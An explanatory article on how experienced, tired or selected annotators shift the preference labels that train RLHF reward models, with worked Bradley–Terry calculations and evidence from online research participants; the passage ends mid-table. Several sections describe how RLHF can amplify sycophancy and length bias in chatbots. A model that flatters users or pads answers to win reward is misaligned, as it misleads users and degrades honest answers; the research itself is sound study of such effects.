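# How experienced professional annotators shape the preferences that reward models learn

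## How preference labels train a reward model and who supplies them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its responses. A company pays people, called annotators, to read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Each choice is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to score any response, and the company then trains its chatbot to produce responses that score well. The method suits qualities that nobody can write an exact test for, such as the clarity of an explanation. Asking for comparisons is practical because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

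Many annotators do this work for months or years, and someone who has judged ten thousand pairs may judge the next one differently from a beginner. Practice may make annotators more accurate, or it may teach them habits that save effort but reduce accuracy. The reward model learns from their labels in either case, but how much this matters is uncertain. No published experiment appears to have compared a reward model trained on labels from veteran annotators, who have already done a lot of similar work, with one trained on labels from newcomers. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and some of it from interviews.

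### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell and how long it had stood. The model in training produces two responses. The short one reads "November 1989, after 28 years". The long one runs to four paragraphs with headings, describes the Cold War fluently, and correctly dates the wall from 1961 to 1989, but gives its duration as 38 years. An annotator sees both responses side by side and picks one.

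Annotators often answer on a graded scale. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie. According to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, in practice almost everyone reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response, so a hesitant annotator and a certain one leave the same record. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes that record as the prompt $x$, the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $Z$ that is 1 or 0. The record does not include the annotator's identity or the date. A company may well store both, but most of the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) take only the comparison as input.

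To get from comparisons to scores, trainers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

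Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Write $y_i^{+}$ for the chosen response in pair $i$, $y_i^{-}$ for the rejected one, and $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the reward model. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

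The loss is the average, over all $N$ pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. The negative logarithm is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the short Berlin Wall response 1.0 and the long one 1.5. These scores imply a probability of 0.38 that the annotator prefers the short one. If the annotator did choose it, the loss is 0.97, and the next training step raises its score relative to the long one's. If the annotator chose the long one, the loss is only 0.47, and the step widens the existing gap. All scores come from the same parameters, so each step also shifts the scores of other responses that resemble these two. Nothing in the procedure checks the arithmetic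 on 1961 and 1989. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since the label records only that the annotator preferred it to the alternative.

In the last stage the chatbot, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, produces new responses and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

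The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the policy's output has moved from that of its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized. The reward model scores the responses at this stage, and no annotator reads them. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and updates the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, so it depends on the annotators just as much.

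Companies repeat this process as their models improve. Lambert explains that the most useful pairs come from the current version of the model or a closely related one, so a company that improves its model wants new comparisons of its responses. Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through 14 stages of data collection. Over repeated rounds, annotators can become experienced, but the pairs they judge also change as the model changes.

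### The annotation workforce in 2026

For two decades the best-known source of cheap human labels was Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where customers posted small jobs for a few cents each. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026, and its workers are no longer available through the company's labelling services either (*Closure FAQs*, 2026). Amazon's documentation had put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Many had already left for competing platforms, an organiser of the workers told CNBC (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models, and the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation. The closure also affects how to read psychologists' research on experienced online participants, because much of it used Mechanical Turk workers,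 whom researchers can no longer sample as a single pool.

AI developers mostly buy labels through data vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The early weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality. If the discarded labels come mainly from people still learning the project, the reward model is trained disproportionately on labels from people with some practice at it.

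The annotators have changed too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that place programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists with AI developers, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. That averages more than $130 per contractor per day, so a full day's work at the top rates is not typical. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates.

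Much of these professionals' work now involves rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, rather than choices between two responses. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for The Verge, in an article that also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. The developers therefore paid experts to write rubrics that would serve as something like a test for other professions. Some of Dzieza's interviewees write rubrics, while others grade them, judge chatbot responses against them, or write ideal responses that would satisfy them.

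A rubric yields more information than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$. A judge marks the criterion as met ($z_j=1$) or not ($z_j=0$), and the response's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets, $\sum_j w_j z_j / \sum_j w_j$. If the criteria for the Berlin Wall question are the right year (weight 2), the right duration (weight 2) and some historical context (weight 1), the short response scores 4/5 and the long one, which gets the duration wrong, scores 3/5. This scoring implies a preference for the short response and shows where the long one failed, whereas the criteria can't be recovered from the preference alone. A judge who does not subtract 1961 from 1989 will still mark the duration as correct in both responses, so rubrics make a lapse of attention easier to locate but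 do not prevent it.

Developers also rely less on pairwise labels in other areas. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds that preference tuning is good at shaping taste but poor at improving correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers skipped it because every training prompt had an automatic correctness check, so they needed no reward model and avoided the noise one would have added.

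*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no such check exists. Rubric-based systems can also depend on preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and judges both by whether the verdict matches a pairwise preference label. Other developers reuse someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its rewards from a public model called Skywork-Reward-V2 and collects no new human labels for that stage. Any habits in the labels behind such a model can carry over into products whose developers had no contact with annotators. Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users by showing two responses in a chat window and recording which one they click, but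 these users are not paid annotators and few of them compare responses full time.

Developers have not made public how much of the newest models' training relies on paid human comparisons. As of 2026, Lambert finds no open model whose developers have released both all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

### Why a veteran might choose differently

Suppose 60% of new annotators choose the short, correct response about the Berlin Wall. The share of experienced annotators who choose it might differ for at least five reasons, some of which would raise it and others lower it.

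Greater skill would raise it, because a person who has caught many plausible errors learns to check dates and sums, and a person who knows the instructions well remembers whether they rank truthfulness above detail. Skill here means doing what the buyer asked. Whether the result also matches what the chatbot's users would want is, according to Lambert, one of the field's open questions.

A learned heuristic would probably lower it. This is a rule of thumb that a person acquires through practice and uses instead of a full evaluation. If longer responses with headings were usually better in earlier batches, an annotator may come to pick them on sight. The rule can work well for hundreds of pairs and save a lot of reading, but it fails on a pair like this one, where the longer response is less correct. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence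 even when the answer is wrong. Annotators may not be aware that they are using such shortcuts.

An annotator taking a strategic shortcut, by contrast, knows how the platform checks and pays for the work and deliberately does what passes. Someone who believes that reviewers compare each label with the majority, and that the majority likes long responses, may choose the long response even after noticing its error. Another may read only the first line of each response because the pay is the same. The label on this pair then depends on the platform's checks. If the platform planted pairs with factual errors among the ordinary ones, the same self-interested annotator could choose the short response instead.

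Fatigue most likely adds noise to the labels. Liu and colleagues list exhaustion among the ordinary causes of poor labels and model a careless label as a coin flip. If an annotator gives a pair proper attention with probability $q$, and would then choose the short response with probability $p$, the overall chance of choosing it is $qp+(1-q)/2$. Someone who picks the short response 80% of the time when alert picks it 65% of the time when half of the labels are coin flips. Careless labels move the rate towards 50%, whether it started above or below. The model is a simplification, because tired annotators may well fall back on a habit such as favouring length, which would bias their errors in one direction.

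The last reason is selection, which can change the workforce's preferences without changing any individual's. Laboratories screen annotators before hiring them, some recruits quit, and platforms remove others. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described Mercor projects on which the time limits shrank as the work went on, and according to the 凤凰网 version, the company replaced people who could not keep up. In the passage Longreads quotes, the people who earn decent money are fast and lucky, have suitable expertise, and do well on the platform's productivity metrics. If the people who stop to subtract 1961 from 1989 are also the slow ones, removing slow workers leaves a workforce that chooses the long response more often, whereas selecting for accuracy would leave one that chooses it less often.

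A single label reveals little about its cause. A vote for the long response can result from habit, a prediction of what the majority will choose, or the departure of slower colleagues. The four personal causes can also affect the same annotator, who may have become better at spotting errors but less willing to look for them.

### Drift and composition change

Drift is a systematic change over time in how the same annotators would label the same pairs. It can be an improvement, as when an annotator learns to check dates. Composition change is a change in the average label because different people are doing the labelling, though no individual has changed. Skill, heuristics and shortcuts produce drift, and selection produces composition change. Fatigue counts as drift only if it builds up over months. Tiredness that a night's sleep cures makes evening labels worse than morning ones, but it doesn't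 make this year's labels differ from last year's.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* offers a convenient way to think about the distinction. It treats each annotator $i$ as a draw from a pool, with a private reward function that produces that person's choices. Adding dates to both parts gives a simple piece of bookkeeping. Let $a_t(i)$ be the share of labels that annotator $i$ supplies at time $t$, and $p_t(i)$ the probability that this person, given the Berlin Wall pair at that time, would choose the short response. The change in the average between time 0 and time 1 is then

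$$\bar p_1-\bar p_0=\underbrace{\sum_i a_1(i)\,\big[p_1(i)-p_0(i)\big]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\sum_i \big[a_1(i)-a_0(i)\big]\,p_0(i)}_{\text{composition change}}$$

The first sum adds up how far the judgement of each person labelling at time 1 has changed. The second keeps everyone's judgement at its starting point and changes only who does the labelling.

A study might find that newcomers choose the short response 60% of the time and veterans 45%. This could be pure drift of minus 15 points, with every veteran starting at 60% and falling to 45% by learning to favour length. But the same data could appear without any annotator changing. Recruits might always have come in two equal groups, careful readers who choose the short response 75% of the time and fast ones who choose it 45% of the time, and the platform might have removed the careful readers for being slow. Newcomers would then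 still average 60% and the remaining veterans 45%. The two effects could also cancel out. If the careful readers leave while the fast ones improve from 45% to 60%, veterans and newcomers both average 60%.

The missing quantity is $p_0(i)$ for the veterans, that is, what they would have chosen when they were new. The choices of today's newcomers are a poor substitute, even setting aside the annotators who have left. A person who joined Mechanical Turk in 2008 and a lawyer whom Mercor hired in 2026 differed from their first day in training, pay and reasons for taking the job. If each judged pairs from the models of the time, they also judged different pairs.

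A change in annotators' habits and a change in who the annotators are look the same in the reward model, because the loss has no term for who made a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled the evaluators and is not a neutral measure of human preference. The cause of a change still matters to the company that buys the labels, because better instructions might correct a habit of favouring length but would not bring back careful readers who had left.

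## How changes in annotators' judgement reach the reward model

A change in an annotator's judgement affects the reward model only if it changes how often they prefer one response to another. If an annotator becomes stricter towards every response by the same amount, the model does not change. Careless labels weaken the ranking that the model learns. The ranking can reverse if many annotators start giving more weight to the same feature, such as length.

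The Berlin Wall pair illustrates all of this. Response A is short and correct, and response B is long and gives the wrong duration. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and in the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of choosing B equals B's score minus A's. If newcomers judge B to be worse by 0.4 in log-odds, they choose it 40.1% of the time. All the numbers for this pair are invented.

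### Careless labels weaken a ranking

Liu and colleagues, who also design payment contracts for annotators, write the chance of careful attention as $\eta$. With that symbol, and with $p$ as the chance that an attentive annotator chooses B, the earlier coin-flip formula becomes

$$\eta p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}=\frac12+\eta\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

Random labels move the win rates closer to 50% but not past it, so the ranking stays the same. If veterans supply 60% of the labels and choose them all at random, while newcomers still label carefully, B wins 46.1% of comparisons and A's lead in the fitted scores falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

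Whether the smaller lead matters depends on how the company uses the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough if the company generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But the size of the lead matters when training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that, under such a penalty, two reward models that agree on every ranking but differ in scale produce different policies. In the ideal solution, a lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of producing the better response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 0.40 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a lead of 0.16 by about 5.

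Reward models seem to tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on a standard test, and one with half randomised still scored 0.757.

The coin-flip model assumes that $\eta$ is the same for every pair, which is probably wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If they also guess more on those prompts, the score differences shrink most on the pairs where careful reading is most important. Subtracting 1961 from 1989 takes more effort than noticing headings, so the reward model might learn less about arithmetic while learning as much as before about layout. Because all its scores come from the same parameters, this could reverse a ranking that would stay the same if annotators guessed equally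 often on every pair.

Carelessness is also hard to detect on close pairs, because if careful annotators split evenly, someone flipping a coin produces the same pattern of labels.

Sun and colleagues also consider an annotator whose errors depend on how far apart the two responses score. The annotator's ability $k$ multiplies the score difference $\Delta r$, so the probability of a correct label is $\sigma(k\,|\Delta r|)$. An ability of zero gives random labels, and a very high ability gives nearly perfect ones. On an obvious pair with a score difference of 5, an annotator with $k=0.5$ is right 92% of the time, while one with full ability who flips a coin on half the pairs is right only 75% of the time. If practice only makes annotators more discerning, $k$ rises and the learned score differences widen, but the responses stay in the same order.

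Under the same model, annotators can appear to get worse without changing. Their accuracy depends on their ability multiplied by the spread in response quality. For normally distributed quality, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators label about 78% of pairs correctly when this product is 2, and about 67% when it is 1. If the product starts at 2 and an improved chatbot's responses vary half as much in quality, accuracy would therefore fall by about ten points, even with the same people working just as hard.

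### Uniform strictness cancels out

Someone who has read ten thousand fluent responses may be harder to impress than a beginner. To see what this does to the labels, write the annotator's view of a response as its score plus a personal bias, $r+b$, as Sun and colleagues do. The annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ if

$$r(x,y_1)+b(x,y_1)>r(x,y_2)+b(x,y_2)$$

An annotator who marks every response down by two points has $b=-2$ on both sides of each comparison. The two terms cancel, so every choice stays the same. A company that collects only comparisons can't detect this change, but it doesn't need to, because the reward model is the same either way.

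Strictness matters when annotators grade responses against a rubric. A grader who becomes stricter about what counts as "some historical context" will give borderline responses lower scores, and comparing new scores with old ones will be misleading.

The strictness must also be uniform to cancel out. An annotator who becomes harsher only about factual errors marks down B but not A. This change in how the annotator weighs one feature against another does reach the reward model.

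### A shared change in weighting can reverse a ranking

Suppose that longer responses usually deserved to win in earlier batches, and veterans have come to add 0.8 in log-odds for length. For them B's disadvantage of 0.4 becomes an advantage of 0.4, and they choose it 59.9% of the time. If they supply 60% of the labels and newcomers the rest, B wins

$$0.6\times 59.9\%+0.4\times 40.1\%=52.0\%$$

of comparisons. The reward model now scores B 0.08 above A. The same number of coin flips left A ahead.

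The Bradley–Terry model has no term for a change in judgement that all annotators share. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the randomness in the labels comes from the annotators' biases, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. If a shared preference for longer responses moves the centre to 0.8 when the first response is longer, the probability of choosing that response becomes $\sigma(\Delta r+0.8)$, and the fitted scores include the extra 0.8 as if it were quality.

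On a single pair, a weaker bias towards length can have the same effect as carelessness. If veterans supplied only 40% of the labels, B would win 48.0% of comparisons, so A's lead would shrink without disappearing, as it would if some labels were coin flips. The two effects differ on a pair where the longer response is better by 0.4, which newcomers choose 59.9% of the time. If 60% of the labels were coin flips, that figure would fall to 53.9%, but if length-favouring veterans supplied the same share, it would rise to 70.1%. Carelessness therefore weakens the preference for the better response on both pairs, while a bias towards length weakens it on the first and strengthens it on the second.

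This calculation does not show that the veterans are wrong, since they may have learned that users do value the extra detail. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that preference labels cannot show whether the veterans are right. Their model gives each annotator $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ towards responses with some attribute, such as length, and adds it to the true score. If the true score of every long response rises by any constant $c$ and every annotator's $\theta_k$ falls by the same $c$, every predicted probability stays the same. The model therefore predicts the same labels whether long responses are better and annotators are neutral about length, or length adds no value and every annotator favours it.

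The company can detect differences between annotators from their labels if it has recorded who judged each pair and the annotators' pairs overlap enough. In the example, it could find that veterans value length 0.8 more than newcomers do. It would still need other evidence, such as fact checks, to decide which group to believe.

The reward model learns even less without annotators' identities, because a 52.0% win rate could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from a single group that is nearly indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the mix of preferences among annotators cannot be identified from anonymous pairwise choices, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

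A change in annotators' judgement reaches the reward model as a consistent preference only to the extent that annotators share it. If one experienced annotator learns to favour long responses and another learns to distrust them, their labels partly cancel. Ferrara and colleagues simulated this with 60 artificial annotators whose average bias towards one attribute was 1.13 in log-odds, although a third of them leaned slightly the other way. On pairs that differed only in that attribute, the favoured side won by 0.70 in log-odds. Shared instructions and feedback could make such cancellation less likely among real annotators, because everyone would learn the same thing from them.

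### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the annotators' average judgement but doesn't change that average. With the workforce in the example, B's win rate settles at 52.0% however many labels the company buys. A small sample might put A ahead by chance, but a very large one would almost always put B ahead. If A really is better, buying more labels makes the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

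The precision may be much lower than the number of labels suggests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of judgements needed to reliably detect which of two options people prefer is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%. A two-point margin (0.02) requires about 6,600 judgements. But the rule assumes independent judgements, and Lee notes that any dependence between them makes detection harder.

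Suppose each label has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, perhaps because the annotators had the same trainer. The variance of the average of $n$ labels is then

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent labels would give the same variance with a sample of only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 labels and a correlation of $\rho=0.05$, the effective sample size is about 20. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is then about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points if the labels were independent. Buying 10,000 labels from the same source would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho = 20$.

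More variety among the annotators would help. Five teams that each supply 200 labels, with the same correlation within each team and none between teams, provide an effective sample of about 91 labels. Teams may have different accidental leanings, which average out, but if every team has learned to favour longer responses, that bias remains.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. Measurements exist for AI judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten repeated ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. People presumably vary more than a single model does, so we can infer little about a human workforce from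 these figures.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to annotators under prolonged stress. They focus on "rater state", meaning a person's mood, attention and emotional control while labelling. They suggest that distressing material and harsh working conditions might lead annotators to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They also predict that this preference will grow with cumulative exposure to such material, which bears directly on veteran annotators.

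Their model mixes two kinds of label. Let $p_0$ be the probability of choosing a response in the normal state, $\delta$ the change in that probability in the altered state, and $f$ the fraction of labels that annotators produce in the altered state. The overall probability is

$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from annotators in the altered state, and the state raises their probability of choosing a response by 15 percentage points, the average probability rises by three points. If the pair was evenly matched before, a reward model that fits the new average exactly gives the favoured response a lead of 0.12. With $\beta=0.1$, that lead would multiply the odds of producing it by 3.3. The average shift, $f\delta$, does not depend on correlation between annotators, although correlation makes it harder to measure.

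The formula applies whatever causes annotators' judgement to change. For the Berlin Wall pair, $f$ is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 19.8 points, which again gives 52.0%. A habit learned from ordinary work could therefore have the same effect as stress.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the psychological part of their paper as a hypothesis. They have no data on annotators, and the values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from people who compare responses. Testing the prediction about exposure would require companies' private records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose auditing chatbots' emotional style, but an audit alone could not show that annotators' stress had caused that style.

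Their warning about testing holds whether or not the hypothesis is right. Companies often test a reward model on labels held out of training. If the same workforce supplied those labels, a model that has learned the workforce's bias does better on the test than one that hasn't. In the example, a model that scores B higher matches 52.0% of the test labels for this pair, while one that scores A higher matches 48.0%.

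### How optimisation can enlarge a bias

The next stage of training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the chatbot's output. Suppose the starting model answers the Berlin Wall question with A half the time and B half the time. The table shows how often it would answer B after ideal training with $\beta=0.1$.

| Source of the labels | Comparisons B wins | B's lead in score | B's share of output |
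|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newcomers only | 40.1% | −0.40 | 2% |
| 40% newcomers, 60% coin flips | 46.1% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 40% newcomers, 60% veterans | 52.0% | +0.08 | 69% |
| Veterans only | 59.9% | +0.40 | 98% |

Replacing 60% of the newcomers' labels with veterans' labels moves B's win rate by 12 points but its share of the output by 67 points. The weak penalty causes the whole difference, since with $\beta=1$ the last column would equal the win rates. Real training is less exact than this, and a real chatbot has far more than two possible responses.

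Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has the attribute in question and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, ideal training changes the attribute's frequency on a given prompt by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

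where $\pi^*$ is the trained policy. The attribute becomes more common if responses that have it tend to receive a larger weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's own responses.

A biased label set therefore need not make the attribute more common. If veterans supplied 40% of the labels, A would keep a small lead and training would reduce B's share from 50% to 31%. The bias would still do harm, because newcomers' labels alone would reduce B's share to 2%. The bias also has little effect on B's share unless the starting model produces both kinds of response fairly often. If it produced B only 1% of the time, the 0.08 lead in the table would raise that to just 2.2%.

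How annotators use a heuristic also matters. Suppose experienced annotators favour length only when two responses are nearly equal, and still mark down clear errors. Across ten pairs, the long response might win 55% of the time on nine and 5% of the time on the tenth. Its average log-odds of winning is then −0.11, even though it is favoured in nine pairs, because the strong preference against it in the tenth outweighs the slight preferences for it in the others. With gentle optimisation, this average determines whether responses get longer or shorter. Strong optimisation gives more weight to extreme scores, so a few long responses with very high rewards could reverse the direction.

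Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot generate several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

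Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the labels before this stage begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to small imbalances in training data, and finds that models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of its evaluations. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which optimises against an AI critic's scores, calls a length bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". Responses ranged from 35% shorter to 34% longer, depending on how strongly the researchers corrected the scores for length.

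Ferrara and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the worked example, although they used DPO, which has no separate reward model, and did not study annotators' experience. They added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who favoured women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. Training raised the model's probability of choosing women's names from 0.50 to 0.96.

They also used a public dataset of comparisons by 227 real annotators. When one response was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time, or by 0.99 in log-odds, though some of the longer responses were surely better. Training a small model on these labels lengthened its average response from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments). The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, almost as strongly, by 0.98. Yet the share of the model's responses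 with such formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the experiment's margin of error. One possible reason is that the paired responses differed in formatting in only 26% of the judgements, compared with 59% for length. The trained model had still learned something about formatting, since it predicted the annotators' choices better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that did not.

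## Experiments with experienced participants on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

The worked examples assumed that veterans' judgement had changed. Psychologists have looked for such changes in another group who do small online jobs for years, the paid participants in their experiments. They are concerned about nonnaivety, which is prior exposure to a task, its materials or its purpose that can change how a person responds. None of these participants were comparing AI responses, so applying the results to annotators means extrapolating from other tasks.

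### A few people do much of the work

More than a decade ago, psychologists pooled the records of 132 academic studies on Mechanical Turk, which included 16,408 submissions from 7,498 workers. The most active 10% of workers supplied 41% of the submissions, and the most active 1% supplied 11%. When the psychologists then advertised a new survey under an account name that no worker knew, the same top 10% made up about a quarter of respondents.

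Larger datasets also show that a small group of experienced workers does most of the work. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) used data from TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk and to which the authors had ties. Workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks made up 11.3% of the workforce and did nearly two-thirds of the work. The most active 5.7%, fewer than 5,000 Americans in an average year, did 42.2% of it. The 72.4% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did only 12.3%.

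Prolific's figures from December 2019 suggest that responses there are spread more evenly among participants. Half of the people who had taken a study in the previous 90 days had completed at least 44 studies in total, and the most active 5% supplied 20% of one week's responses. That 20% is not directly comparable with the figure from Robinson and colleagues, because it covers a single week, whereas they grouped workers by how much they had ever done.

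Researchers' entry rules favour experienced participants. On Mechanical Turk, researchers could reject poor work, and later researchers could filter workers by their approval rates. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, call it standard practice to require a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks. According to Robinson and colleagues, the 100-task requirement alone excluded close to 35% of workers. Researchers use similar rules on Prolific. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of how people spot fraudulent links in emails, admitted only participants with a 95% approval rate and at least 50 earlier submissions.

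Robinson and colleagues mainly blame such rules for the shortage of newcomers in research, but their own experiment suggests that the main cause is veterans claiming tasks first. When they opened a study to every worker on the site, only seven of roughly 250 participants had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and 63% had completed at least 5,000. Veterans spend more time on the site, and some use software that helps them grab desirable tasks quickly. The researchers obtained a sample of newcomers only by excluding anyone who had completed more than 50 tasks. An AI developer that opens a labelling project to all workers might likewise get most of its labels from veterans.

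Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, announced a setting that lets researchers on Prolific specify the minimum or maximum number of studies a participant has completed on the platform. The count excludes studies taken elsewhere, such as at university or on a competing site, so a low number doesn't guarantee a naive participant. Prolific also limits how fast people accumulate experience. When many participants are competing for few places, its system gives priority to those who have spent less time on studies recently, and it relaxes the limit when a study fills slowly. The company acknowledges that stricter limits slow down data collection.

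These rules complicate any comparison of veterans with newcomers. Veterans who still have a 95% approval rate have learned from thousands of tasks, but they are also the workers whose submissions researchers kept accepting. A difference between the groups can therefore reflect drift, selection or both. The best way to separate drift from selection is to test the same people more than once.

### Testing the same people twice

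Two groups of researchers ran experiments with experienced participants and reached opposite results. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) recruited people who had already completed 12 tasks for a large replication project and gave them the same tasks again. In experiments of this kind, each person sees one of two versions of a question at random, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. A classic example asks one group whether Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and the other whether it is higher than 45,000 feet. Everyone then estimates the height, and people who saw the larger number give higher estimates.

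In *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017) repeated nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language. One was the Simon task, in which people press a left or right button according to what appears on the screen. They respond faster when the target appears on the same side as the correct button. In each experiment, 80 people took part a second time with the same materials and another 80 did so with new ones.

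| | Chandler and colleagues | Zwaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12, mainly judgements and decisions | 9, on perception, memory and language |
| Time between sessions | A few days, a week or a month | 3 or 4 days |
| Source of the effect | Difference between groups of people | Difference between trials for the same person |
| What changed on return | The version of the question, for some | The words or images, for half |
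| Effect on return | About a quarter smaller | No smaller |

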